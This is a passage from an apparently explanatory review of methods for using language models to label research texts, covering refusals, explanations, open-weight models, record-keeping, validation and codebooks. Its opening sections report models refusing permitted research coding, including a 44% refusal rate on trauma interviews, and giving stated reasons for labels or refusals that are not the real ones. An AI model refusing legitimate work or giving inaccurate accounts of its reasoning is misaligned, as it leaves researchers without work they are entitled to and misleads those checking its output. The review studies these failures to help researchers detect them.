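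Refusals can be far more common than this. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), language models asked to propose codes for interviews with survivors of firearm violence refused 44% of requests on average. They often refused to code passages about race and sexual activity, which were central topics of the original study. Proposing codes is a looser task than applying a codebook, so the 44% may not carry over to labelling, but similar refusals could affect any study of sensitive subjects.

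*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models, when asked to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive terms, refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Refusal rates were highest for a dataset with many explicit references to social groups, which probably led the models to overestimate the harm. If refusals follow the same pattern in labelling, a study that compares posts about different groups will lose more posts about some groups than others.

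Companies also differ in what they block. For *Dual Standards* (2026), researchers asked three models to judge how heavily chatbots had moderated their replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every request on safety grounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed them all. What a company blocks can also change over time. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked models to reproduce text about more than 400 social issues and found evidence of unannounced policy changes.

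*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) counted refusals by searching responses for phrases such as "I cannot" and flagging any response shorter than 50 characters, with many of the matches then checked by hand. The length rule doesn't work for numerical ratings, where a proper answer is a single character, or for most labels, which are just as short. Forcing the model to return 0, 1 or 2 may hide refusals altogether, because a model that can't decline may return a 0. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend allowing a "cannot judge" answer, which makes such cases visible. People can then label the refused texts and include them in the check sample.

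### Why a model's explanation may not explain the label

A model's explanation for choosing a label may not be the real reason, even though it is usually fluent and relevant. For example, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that in the first round of requests, GPT-4.1's stated reason for 103 of its 166 refusals was the length of the text. Shortening the texts helped in some cases, but the model refused some of the shortened texts too and again gave length as the reason.

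A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces its label, by predicting one piece of text after another. If the label comes first, the model generates an explanation to fit it. If the reasoning comes first, it can affect the label but may omit the deciding factor. For example, a model that rates business plans more highly when they mention a famous investor could justify each rating by the plan's quality and never mention the investor.

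Turning on longer reasoning to make labels easier to explain can also change the labels. Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 compare two descriptions of new businesses 120 times with little reasoning and 120 times with a lot. With more reasoning, the average score rose from 55 to 65 out of 100, and the scores became more spread out. This was a single comparison with no correct answer, so it doesn't show which setting was better.

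Camuffo and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep explanations separate from the data they analyse. An explanation can still suggest a cause to test. If the model says it labelled a statement as an attack because of the word "disgrace", the researcher can remove the word and run the statement again several times. They can also change something that the explanation left out, such as the speaker's party. If the label changes with the party, the explanation was incomplete at best. (Explanations can also sway the people who check the labels, which a later section covers.)

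### Testing each part of a construct

Even perfect agreement with human coders would not show how a model reached its labels. Pita argues that a model may use a *shortcut*, a feature of the text that tends to occur with the construct but isn't part of it. Words about pain often appear in texts that express moral concern for others. A model that relies only on such words could agree with human coders most of the time but mislabel texts that mention pain without expressing moral concern, or the reverse.

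Human coders can take the same shortcut, and then their agreement with the model does not reveal the error. Pita cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the speakers were to each other. The model's judgements correlated with the humans' at 0.21 to 0.35, but neither correlated at more than about 0.12 with whether the pair exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative phrasing as a sign of rejection, whereas in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

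Pita also points to labels that reverse with the wording of the prompt. The example comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care and authority. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each type, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as authority. In another study, researchers showed it all the types at once and asked which applied. It then used the authority label so often that fewer than one in five of the comments it marked belonged there. A model applying a stable definition of authority should not vary this much.

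As a remedy, Pita proposes splitting the construct into the parts that its theory requires and testing each part separately. The model answers a yes-or-no question about each part and quotes the passage that supports its answer. The researcher's written rule then combines the answers into a label. The care foundation has three questions. The invented sentences below show how they work under the simplest rule, which requires a yes to all three.

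| Sentence | Does it refer to suffering or vulnerability? | Is the welfare of a sentient being at stake? | Does the writer take a moral stance towards it? | Care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is shameful that they left the old man in pain." | Yes: "in pain" | Yes: "the old man" | Yes: "shameful" | Yes |
| "Three patients had second-degree burns." | Yes: "burns" | Yes: "patients" | No | No |
| "The dialogue was painful and I hated it." | Yes: "painful" | No | No | No |

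A model that relied on words about pain would put all three sentences in the category. When each question is answered separately, a reviewer can see that a mistake on the second sentence, for example, came from the question about moral stance, and can rewrite that question. Pita's rule would normally be a regression fitted to human labels, which gives each question a weight. If the theory treats moral stance as essential but its weight is near zero, the researcher revises the questions and tries again.

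Pita's paper contains no new data, and the method has yet to be demonstrated. It is likely to succeed only in part, because the same proprietary model answers the smaller questions and could take a shortcut on any of them, then quote a passage that happens to fit. The weights also depend on human labels that may contain the shared mistakes he describes. The method needs a construct with a worked-out theory, which rules out categories that researchers develop from the texts as they read. Still, a quoted passage gives the reviewer something definite to check, and a written rule can't change without the researcher knowing.

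### Would an open-weight model be better?

Several groups of researchers think social scientists should avoid proprietary models where they can. *The dangers of using proprietary LLMs for research* (Ollion, Shen and colleagues, 2024) weighs the merits and limits of these models for social science. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that psychologists prioritise open models and report their methods in a standard way. The main argument is that researchers have more control over a model when they can download its weights. They can keep the weights, run them without hidden prompts or filters, read the full output probabilities and share the model with others if the licence allows. The European Open Source AI Index calls the ability to keep a copy a critical safeguard for reproducibility.

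Control over the version does not guarantee identical results. Barrie, Argyle and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Research Methods*, say that exact reproducibility often cannot be achieved in work with language models, because results depend on prompts, versions and settings. With open weights the researcher can fix all of these, but hardware and software can still cause small differences. Open weights do not guarantee accurate labels either, since the three open-weight models that Kotte tested made errors.

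Open weights also rarely explain an individual error. They give a researcher billions of numbers, but there is no routine method for working out from them why a statement received a particular label. Michaelov and colleagues say that open weights are only sometimes enough for studying a model's internal workings, and that such work may also need the training data. A few models, such as OLMo and Pythia, come with their training data, so a researcher can at least search it for text the model may have memorised. Open weights do reliably let a researcher experiment by changing one word, or by rerunning the identical model next year, to see whether the label changes.

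Defenders of proprietary models can reply that nobody demands a full explanation from human coders. A student coder who mislabels a statement may not know why, and may offer a reason that only seems right afterwards. Social scientists have long dealt with this by measuring agreement, and Camuffo and colleagues propose treating the model as one more coder under the same discipline. The comparison is fair up to a point, but five coders have different habits, which partly cancel out and which the project leader can compare. With one model, the same tendencies affect the whole collection. This is a reason to measure its errors more carefully, in each group, but not to reject labels whose errors have been measured well.

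For a finished collection, a proprietary model with saved labels and a good check sample can support a sound study, even if nobody learns why particular labels are wrong. The case for open weights is much stronger when labelling will continue for years or when other researchers need to apply the same instrument to new texts. However, running a large model locally takes skill and powerful, expensive computers. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, describe a trade-off between the transparency of open models and the performance of proprietary ones, and ask whether researchers always need the most advanced model. A researcher can answer that for a given task by testing both kinds of model against the same reference labels.

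### What to record

Whichever model they use, researchers should keep enough information to trace any label back to the request that produced it.

| Record | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Provider, exact model version, and date and time of every request | Shows which labels came before and after a change, even if the change comes to light later |
| Access route, and whether memory or web search was on | Different routes can involve different hidden prompts and filters |
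| Full prompt, codebook version and all settings | Small differences in any of these can change labels |
| Raw response to every request, including refusals, errors and repeated attempts | Preserves the evidence after the model's retirement and lets others count the gaps |
| Code that turns responses into categories | Separates the model's mistakes from conversion mistakes |
| For open-weight models: a copy of the weights, their source and download date, and the software and hardware | Lets someone else run the same model under similar conditions |

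For a proprietary model, the raw responses are the most important thing to record, because it may be impossible to produce them again. With them, another researcher can repeat every step from converting the responses into categories to running the final regression. If the texts are sensitive, the original researcher can remove personal details before sharing the responses and keep the full set in secure storage.

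Labelling texts in random order spreads the effect of an unannounced model change across the groups being compared. Suppose a researcher instead labels all of one party's statements in March and all of the other party's in June. Such a change in May would then create differential error, making the parties seem to differ when only the model had changed.

### When to test again

Camuffo and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rerunning the model on it whenever its version changes. The set should have reference labels and enough texts from every group being compared, and it should not be used to improve the prompt. It helps to run the model on the set twice on the first day, because the number of labels that differ shows how much variation to expect when nothing has changed.

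Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare the old and new runs. For example, a fixed set might contain 150 texts from each of two groups, with 15 errors in each group. If a new version corrects ten errors in group A and makes ten new ones in group B, accuracy is still 90%, but the error rates are now 3% and 17%, and a comparison of the groups that was sound before may now be wrong. The researcher should count how many labels changed, in which direction and in which group. A set of 300 texts will catch only large shifts. If a new version changes one label in a hundred, about three of the 300 will differ, which might be ordinary variation.

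| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model version, hosting company or settings | Rerun the fixed set and compare it with the old run label by label |
| Wording of the prompt | Do the same, even for changes that seem trivial |
| A definition in the codebook | Have people relabel the fixed set under the new definition, then rerun it |
| The collection, for example new years, sources or languages | Rerun the fixed set, and have people label a random sample of the new texts |
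| Nothing that anyone has announced, in a project that lasts months | Rerun the fixed set at regular intervals |

New material needs fresh human labels because the fixed set contains only old texts. A model that labels every statement from 2024 correctly may still mislabel a slogan from 2026, and rerunning it on the old statements would not reveal that error.

Where a service returns probabilities, the one-letter test gives a cheap early warning. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks of one model cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a method based on exam-style questions. An alarm is only a reason to rerun the fixed set. *You've Changed* (2025) acknowledges that such tests can detect a change in a model but can't establish that the change affected someone's results. If the fixed set shows a real shift, the safest course is to relabel the whole collection with one version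 and check it again, because mixing labels from two versions would make the error rate depend on when each text was processed.

### What journals and reviewers ask for

Michaelov and colleagues knew of only one research venue policy on the study of closed models. It covers a group of language technology conferences and merely tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. They propose that editors require a checklist on whether each model is stable, identifiable and open to outside testing.

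Feuerriegel and colleagues produced a broader checklist for behavioural and social science, called GUIDE-LLM. They began with 29 candidate items, and 14 remained after a final vote by 80 experts, in which each item needed more than two-thirds support. These include the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the full prompts, the code, any human validation and any processing of the output. Refusals have no item of their own, so they fit best under processing. Transcripts of the model's responses did not reach the threshold and are optional. The checklist is a recommendation. It covers what to report, so a study could complete every item and still have poor labels.

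Journals' general replication rules also apply to studies that use machine-generated labels. Political Analysis (2025), a leading journal of political methodology, requires authors to make their data and code public after conditional acceptance, and its own team reproduces the results before final acceptance. Authors who have archived their labels can meet this standard for every step after the labelling, but they can't promise that a proprietary model will return the same labels again. The journal asks authors to tell the editor at submission about any requirement they can't meet, so that is the time to raise this limitation.

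## Deciding when human checking is required

Reporting checklists call for a description of any human check, but how much checking a set of labels needs depends largely on what the labels are for. Some researchers want a check for every new task, while others point out that checking is slow and expensive and that recent models often match human coders.

### The case for checking every task

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) argue that researchers must compare machine labels with human ones for each new task. They worried that earlier tests of language models had used a few public datasets, which the models might have memorised along with their labels. They therefore used 11 datasets from password-protected archives or directly from the original researchers. From these they took 27 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet criticises a scientific paper or whether a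 speech in Congress opposes immigration.

For each task, the researchers gave GPT-4 the original coders' instructions, or a paraphrase when the wording was unavailable. They compared its labels with the human labels on 250 texts, revised the prompt based on the mistakes, and then tested the revised prompt on 1,000 other texts.

| Score across the 27 tasks | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
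| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

In eight tasks, precision and recall both exceeded 0.7. In nine others, at least one fell below 0.5, so GPT-4 missed more than half of the texts that belonged in the category, or more than half of the texts it put there did not belong.

It would have been hard to tell in advance which tasks would go badly. GPT-4 had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81 on two tasks that used the same collection of political speeches. The length and reading difficulty of the texts did not predict its performance. It did poorly where the original human coders had often disagreed, but good agreement among the coders was only a weak sign that it would do well. Revising the prompt usually brought small gains.

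Pangakis and Wolken ran these tests in 2023 on GPT-4, which is now an old model. Current models would probably do better on many of the tasks, so the failure rate of one in three is out of date. Some of the apparent errors may also be the human coders' mistakes. The variation between tasks is harder to dismiss, because a newer model could score higher on average and still do badly on a few tasks. To find out whether their own task is one of these, researchers have to check some of the labels.

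### Prediction and estimation

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that the need for human labels depends on the researcher's purpose. In a *prediction problem*, the researcher uses text to forecast something that others record anyway, such as whether a bill passes a house of Congress. In an *estimation problem*, the researcher needs the label itself as a measurement, and might, for example, label each bill's policy topic to see how topics vary with the sponsor's party.

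Congress records which bills pass, so a researcher can score a model's forecasts of passage without labelling anything. The main danger is that the answers were already in the model's training data. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions from 1973 to 2016 and asked it to write the rest. It completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. Success on these old bills is therefore weak evidence that the model could forecast new ones.

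(The forecasts were not impressive anyway. GPT-4o was right about the House for 91.2% of the bills, but only 7.4% of them passed, so answering "fails" every time would have been right for 92.6%.)

Their main condition for prediction is therefore that the test texts do not overlap with the training data. A researcher can ensure this by downloading an open-weight model and testing it only on texts published after the model's release. Documents that have always been confidential can also serve as test texts.

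A bill's policy topic isn't recorded until somebody reads the bill and decides what it is. When a machine label replaces that reading, any errors in it pass into any regression that uses the label. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a general assurance of accuracy isn't enough in this case, because it doesn't rule out differential error. A model would be safe for every possible analysis only if it reproduced the human measurement on every text.

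Ludwig and colleagues also show how much results can depend on the choice of model and prompt. They had five OpenAI models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, with nine prompts for each model. They then related the labels to the company's share returns. The estimated relationship varied in size and even in direction across the 45 combinations. Without any reference labels, a researcher would have no good reason to prefer one of these estimates to another.

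Estimation problems therefore need a check sample, and most studies that count or compare machine labels are estimation problems. The sample doesn't have to be huge. Ludwig and colleagues ran simulations with bills whose topics trained people had already labelled. They used the human labels for 250 of 5,000 bills to remove the bias, and 125 gave similar results. A later section explains the correction.

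### The case for checking less

Human raters are slow and expensive. In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) estimate that rating 100,000 church sermons on ten attributes would cost about $700,000 with human workers paid $15 an hour, $1,083 with GPT-5, and $43 with GPT-5's smallest version. They also found that GPT was "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators" across more than 1,000 tasks and that the wording of the prompt had little effect. Asirvatham works at OpenAI, and Mokski did the research while working there.

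Human coders also make mistakes. Hansen's Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (2026) lists inattention, burnout and standards that shift as coders learn. Workers hired online may also hand the job to a language model, and Hansen cites one estimate that 33% to 46% of them do. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a model labelled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training. If the available coders are worse than the model, comparing its labels with theirs will count some of its correct answers as errors.

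Suitable coders are sometimes hard to find. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) describes a circular problem in multilingual research, in which researchers turn to models because good human labels are scarce but need those labels to check the models.

Cost is a much stronger argument against labelling everything by hand than against checking a sample. At $7 a sermon, checking 250 would cost $1,750. Expert coders would charge more, and a careful project would have at least two people label each text, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the $700,000 needed to label every sermon.

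The strength of recent models is a better argument against requiring human checking. In *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) ask why researchers should still favour trained human coders once they have a good codebook. They answer that the codebook leaves open which model and prompt to use. They had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google label the tone of congressional speeches about immigration from 1880 to 2020. The estimated gap between the parties changed in size and statistical significance with the model and prompt.

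This seems to conflict with Asirvatham and colleagues' finding that prompt wording matters little. The results may be compatible, since Dell and Rambachan varied the model as well as the prompt, and a modest change in labels can alter a regression result. They also suggest that standardised software like the kind Asirvatham and colleagues built may make the choice of prompt matter less.

Models can agree on a wrong label, so agreement among several models doesn't remove the need for human checking. Dell and Rambachan cite a study by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so agreement between two of the best models may be less reassuring than it looks.

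Human coders make mistakes, which is a reason to choose better ones and to settle their disagreements. Both are more affordable when the coders label only a few hundred texts. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide before labelling how much agreement the intended use requires, and not to expect near-perfect agreement from a model if people agree only moderately with one another. Even *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, where the model matched a senior researcher, recommends case-by-case validation.

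### Testing labels without trustworthy human ones

Hansen proposes a test for cases in which no reliable human labels exist. The idea is that a good label should help a model write something like the original text. The test has four steps:

1. The model labels a passage, for example as negative in tone.
2. A second prompt asks the model to write many new passages with that label, matching the original's general subject, style and length.
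3. Another program converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the new passages are to the original.
4. The label fails if the original is clearly further from the new passages than they typically are from one another.

The result counts only if two other tests succeed. When the model labels passages it invented, it must give each one the label it was told to write for, and passages written for different labels must be distinguishable in meaning.

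Claude 4.5 Sonnet's "negative" label for a paragraph from a bank's annual report passed the check. The model correctly labelled all 100 negative passages it had invented, and the closeness score was 0.623, just above the cut-off of 0.621. On a five-point scale, the model called two other passages "mostly negative", but it gave that label to only 5% to 7% of the "mostly negative" passages it invented for them. This is useful to know before labelling a large collection, because the model can't distinguish that category from its neighbours.

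Hansen then tried the test on two sets of 100 sentences from financial news. In the set where human coders had all agreed, 82% of the machine labels passed the test and 92% matched the human label. In the set where the coders had often disagreed, 68% passed and 65% matched. Some labels passed but contradicted the human label. In several of these cases, the coders had chosen "neutral" for news that could plausibly move a share price, so the model may well have been right.

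Passing the test is fairly weak evidence that a label is valid, though, because the test assumes validity and rejects it only if the text comparison gives strong evidence against it. Hansen also acknowledges that a model could pass if it made matching mistakes when reading and writing, for example by swapping "positive" and "negative" in both, but considers this highly unlikely.

That seems right for positive and negative, but a milder version is easier to imagine when the construct is disputed. Suppose a model labels any criticism of a policy as an attack on an opponent. If asked to write attacks, it would write criticisms of policy, label them as attacks and rate them as similar to the original. It could pass all three tests while measuring something other than what the researcher meant.

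The test also doesn't measure how often the labels depart from the codebook, or whether they do so more often in one group than another. It can reject correct labels too, as it did with one saying that a bank's earnings call discussed technology. Some models may also refuse to write hate speech that they can identify. The method is best used to find unworkable categories, alongside human labels where people can produce them.

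Pangakis and Wolken suggest that if people can't label a construct reliably, it may be unclear whether a model can. Ludwig and colleagues ask researchers to be honest about why they lack a trustworthy measurement. If none is possible even in principle, the construct needs more thought. If one exists but the researcher would rather not pay for it, they should pay for a small sample.

### What researchers do, and what else they could test

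Published studies do not always report a check for every task. Of the eight tasks for which Desai and colleagues found no reported validation, five produced measurements for a main analysis. In one paper, researchers used a model to label headlines for four concepts but validated only the concept most central to their question. When researchers did report validation, they mostly relied on one kind of evidence, usually a comparison with existing measurements.

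Some of those comparisons were weak. One used 50 labelled posts from a collection of 68,000. If a category made up 10% of that collection, a random sample of 50 posts would contain about five examples of it. Seven papers compared the model with an off-the-shelf tool such as a dictionary program, and five of them had not validated the tool for the task. A model and a tool can agree because both count unpleasant words, even when their labels are wrong.

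Desai and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence. The questions in this table follow theirs, with negative campaigning as the example.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | Is the share of attacks believable to someone who knows the campaign? |
| Convergent | Do they match an accepted measure of the same construct? | Do they agree with reference labels? |
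| Hypothesis | Do they behave as theory predicts? | If theory says challengers attack more than incumbents, do the labels show it? |
| Predictive | Do they track something outside the texts? | Do voters describe the same campaigns as negative in surveys? |
| Discriminant | Do they measure a related construct by mistake? | Does the model wrongly label gloomy statements that attack nobody? |
| Content | Do they cover every part of the construct? | Does the model find attacks on character as well as on voting records? |

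The last two are especially useful with language models, and they can take little work. A researcher can pick 30 gloomy statements that attack nobody and count how many the model labels as attacks. The researcher can find a mistaken definition this way in an afternoon, though the result isn't an error rate for the collection.

All of these tests depend on knowing what the construct is. For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named it in a word or short phrase, such as "offensive", without defining it. Human coders from the same discipline may share an understanding of such a word, but the researcher can't tell whose understanding a model applies. Desai and colleagues advise researchers to label some texts themselves, partly because doing so forces them to decide what the construct covers.

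### A rule based on how the labels will be used

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI, the amount of checking lawyers should do depends on the tool and the task. The Bar Examiner explains that using AI to review documents calls for more checking than using it to generate ideas.

The following rule gives the minimum check for each use. It draws together the evidence so far, but none of the researchers above proposes it in this form.

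| Use of the labels | Minimum human check |
|---|---|
| Exploring a collection for ideas | No formal check |
| Filtering, when people will read every hit | Random sample of the rejected texts |
| Publishing a share, average or other estimate | Random sample of the whole collection, or full reading if it is small |
| Comparing groups | Random sample from each group |
| Measuring a rare category | Targeted review of all the machine's hits, plus a random sample of the rest |
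| Deciding something about a named person | Full reading of the texts behind every label that could count against them |

In exploratory work, a wrong label usually wastes only time, because a researcher who follows a false lead will find out when they test the idea properly on other texts. But a rough count made in the first week may end up in the published article, and the labels behind it then need the check required for a published estimate.

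When a model filters texts, readers will notice the irrelevant ones it kept, but nobody sees the relevant ones it rejected. In *MetaPersona* (2026), a model selected empirical social science papers with a precision of 86% and a recall of 97%. A person reading the selected papers could throw out the 14% that didn't qualify, but the 3% of qualifying papers that the model missed would be lost. In tests by Pangakis and Wolken, recall was higher than precision in 20 of the 27 tasks, so they suggest using language models as filters. But the median recall was 83%, which means losing about one relevant text in six, and in the worst task GPT-4 missed three in four. The sample that people check should therefore come from the rejected texts.

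A published estimate describes the whole collection, so it needs a human-checked random sample, unless the collection is small enough to check in full. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) reviewed 257 papers, checked every machine label against its paper, and looked for labels the model had missed. Sampling so few texts would have saved little work and left errors in the data.

Researchers comparing groups need to check enough texts from each group to detect whether labeling errors differ between them. A single sample from the whole collection may include only a handful of texts from a small group. All the wrong conclusions that Baumann and colleagues counted came from comparisons of this kind. Researchers studying trends over time likewise need to check enough texts from each period.

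When a category is rare, people need to check both the texts the machine accepts and those it rejects. Suppose 500 of 100,000 texts belong to a category, and the machine finds 80% of them but wrongly adds 1% of the others. It returns 1,395 texts, of which 400 belong. People can read all of these and remove the 995 mistakes. But another 100 relevant texts remain among the 98,605 rejected ones, and a random sample of 500 rejected texts would probably contain one or none. Reading the accepted texts therefore corrects precision, but recall stays uncertain unless the sample of rejected texts is very large or well chosen.

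Further targeted review is optional for most uses. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text at least five times, with some randomness in its output. About 85% of texts got the same label every time, and accuracy was 19% higher on these than on the rest. A researcher with time left after checking the random sample could next read the texts whose labels varied, since errors are more common among them.

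The rule for named people is based less on experiments than on the limits of sampling. If a model flags 400 employees for misconduct and 95% of the flags are correct, 20 people have been wrongly flagged. Checking a sample would let reviewers estimate the error rate, but not identify everyone affected. If a missing label could also harm someone, such as by excluding them from a compensation scheme, reviewers need to read the unflagged files too.

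Formal Opinion 512 is more permissive about documents. In an example reproduced by the law firm Joseph Hollander, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries of a subset of contracts by hand and found them accurate may not need to read the whole set. A commentary in the National Law Review calls this guidance incomplete and argues that past experience with a tool can't justify less verification. Both positions have some merit. A good test result on a random subset supports a claim about the whole set, such as roughly how many contracts contain a certain clause, but if a client's rights depend on one contract, the lawyer should read that contract.

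## Writing the codebook and making the reference labels

Most of these checks compare machine labels with reference labels, so researchers need a codebook and some careful human labelling before they can measure a model's errors. Using a language model makes it easy to skip this work. Halterman and Keith observe in *What is a protest anyway?* (2026) that human coders would ask what counts as a protest, whereas a model labels every text without any warning that the category is vague.

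### Defining the construct

The same word can stand for different constructs. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of two projects that record political events. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, treats rallies in support of a person or cause as protests, while the CAMEO coding scheme excludes them. If a model labels a march in support of a president as a protest, the label is correct only under the first definition, so a researcher who never wrote a definition can't say whether the model was right.

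Researchers also need to decide whether the label describes what the text says or something it may not state, such as its author's actual views. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2026) reports that models' estimates of party positions, based on manifestos, diverged from expert judgements on decentralisation, where parties avoid stating unpopular positions. The experts presumably knew things about the parties that the manifestos left out. The models may have been right if the label means the position a party states, but the experts were probably right if it means the position the party holds.

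A researcher coding negative campaigning has to decide whether it includes criticising a policy, criticising a whole party, or reciting an opponent's voting record without comment. These decisions should follow from the study's question. A researcher asking whether hostile campaigns put voters off will probably exclude polite disagreement about tax, but one studying how much candidates talk about their rivals would include it.

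### Writing the rules

Halterman and Keith recommend a fixed format that both people and models can use. Each category has an exact label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what to include and exclude, and examples with reasons. An entry for negative campaigning might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | ATTACK |
| Definition | The statement criticises the opponent's character, conduct or record. |
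| Include | Criticism that leaves out the opponent's name, if readers can tell who it refers to |
| Exclude | Criticism of a policy that makes no claim about the opponent |
| Example that fits | "She missed half the council's meetings." This criticises her conduct. |
| Example that does not fit | "The new tax will hurt small shops." This criticises only a policy. |

The exclusions matter most for cases near the boundary between two categories. In the codebook for political violence in Pakistan that Halterman and Keith adapted, a clash between two crowds is a riot, but a clash between students and police is a violent political demonstration. If coders are told only that the second case is not a riot, they still have to choose among eleven categories.

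Putting existing codebooks into this format helped on some tasks. F1 for types of protest rose from 0.48 to 0.61 with one small model and from 0.51 to 0.65 with another. The format made little difference for party manifestos, where the codebook has 142 categories and F1 never exceeded 0.21.

### Piloting the codebook

The next step is to try the codebook on a small random sample of the collection. At least two people label the same texts independently, using only the written codebook, and then calculate their agreement. If they confer while labelling, the figure will partly reflect their conversation, which the model has no access to.

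The coders then go through their disagreements and look for the cause of each. If one of them misread the text, the codebook can stay as it is. If they interpreted a vague rule differently, or met a case that no rule covers, they need to clarify the rule or add one. Sometimes the text supports both labels. Their decisions belong in the codebook, because a model or a later team can't follow an unwritten understanding.

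Nakamura and colleagues found that human labellers agreed much more after a codebook was revised. Three people labelled 100 passages from American policy discussions during Cold War crises, deciding whether each dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.27. One of them then wrote a fuller codebook, with clearer definitions, guidance on passages that mix the two subjects, and four examples. When all three labelled the texts again, alpha rose to about 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, although two small ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

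Part of the human improvement may have come from reading the same texts twice. The revised codebook also improved labelling by the study's crowd workers, which is cleaner evidence because each worker saw the texts only once, with a randomly assigned codebook. Even so, 0.64 is just below the usual minimum of 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

Coders should test a revised codebook on new texts and keep revising until agreement reaches the level the researcher chose in advance. They should leave the pilot texts out of the check sample, since they wrote the rules with those texts in mind.

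For the check sample, two people again label every text independently. They record their agreement before discussing the texts, because agreement after discussion is bound to look better. They then settle their differences by discussion or with the help of a third person, and the settled labels become the reference labels. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025), for example, had expert coders deliberate over news articles about municipal budget reforms in Spain. The original labels are also worth keeping, because they show which texts were hard.

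### Choosing the coders

Coders need to know enough about the subject to understand the texts, and they need practice with the codebook, though this can be brief. Nakamura and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu in which the coders labelled 20 texts, reconciled their differences and then labelled the rest. At least one coder should be someone who did not write the codebook, because its author may fill gaps in it from memory without noticing.

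Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, are cheaper but often unsuitable. Nakamura and colleagues compared them with specialists at finding United Nations speeches that treat climate change as a security threat and at finding World Bank loan conditions about fiscal policy. For each task, they chose the ten texts with the most agreement among language models and the ten with the least. The table shows the share of identical labels. The students in the table are the three researchers themselves.

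| Who is compared | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Specialists with models | 90% | 56% |
| Specialists with crowd workers | 68% | 66% |
| Crowd workers with one another | 60% | 66% |

Crowd workers agreed with one another on only 60% of the clear texts, where chance agreement would be 50%. They were all native English speakers with good approval ratings, and they had passed attention checks. Specialists agreed with one another on the disputed texts no more often than students did. However, the samples were small and the codebooks were short.

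It is also hard to stop crowd workers from using language models. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes field experiments in which use remained common even after researchers asked workers not to use the models or made it harder to do so. One task was summarising scientific abstracts, which is more tempting to hand to a model than a yes-or-no label. But if workers use models in a labelling project, the "human" labels are really machine labels, and comparing them with the model's output shows only how well two models agree.

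Crowd workers can still be useful when the category is close to everyday language and many people label each text. In 2016, Benoit and colleagues combined crowd workers' labels for sentences from British party manifestos. The resulting estimates of the parties' economic and social positions were close to experts' estimates. A codebook that is demanding or relies on specialist knowledge requires trained coders.

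Some judgements also depend on who is reading. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) cites evidence that coders' backgrounds systematically influence their labels. A team that labels jokes as offensive or harmless should include people from the groups the jokes are about and keep each person's label, not only the majority label.

### Do human labels deserve to be the standard?

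In one analysis in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), every language model's labels gave a positive relationship where the human labels gave a negative one. The usual conclusion, that the models were wrong, follows only if the human labels are the better measurement.

Doubts about this began soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that ChatGPT labelled texts for relevance, stance, topic and framing better than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Pita gives the margin over crowd workers as 25%. ChatGPT was also more consistent from run to run than trained coders were with one another, although a model can make the same mistake on every run.

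This result cast doubt on crowd workers' labels more than on human labels in general, because other people had supplied the correct answers. Later models also did not do well on every task. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) includes two tasks from Gilardi and colleagues, and the best-scoring model matched the reference labels for 95% of texts on relevance but only 65% on stance.

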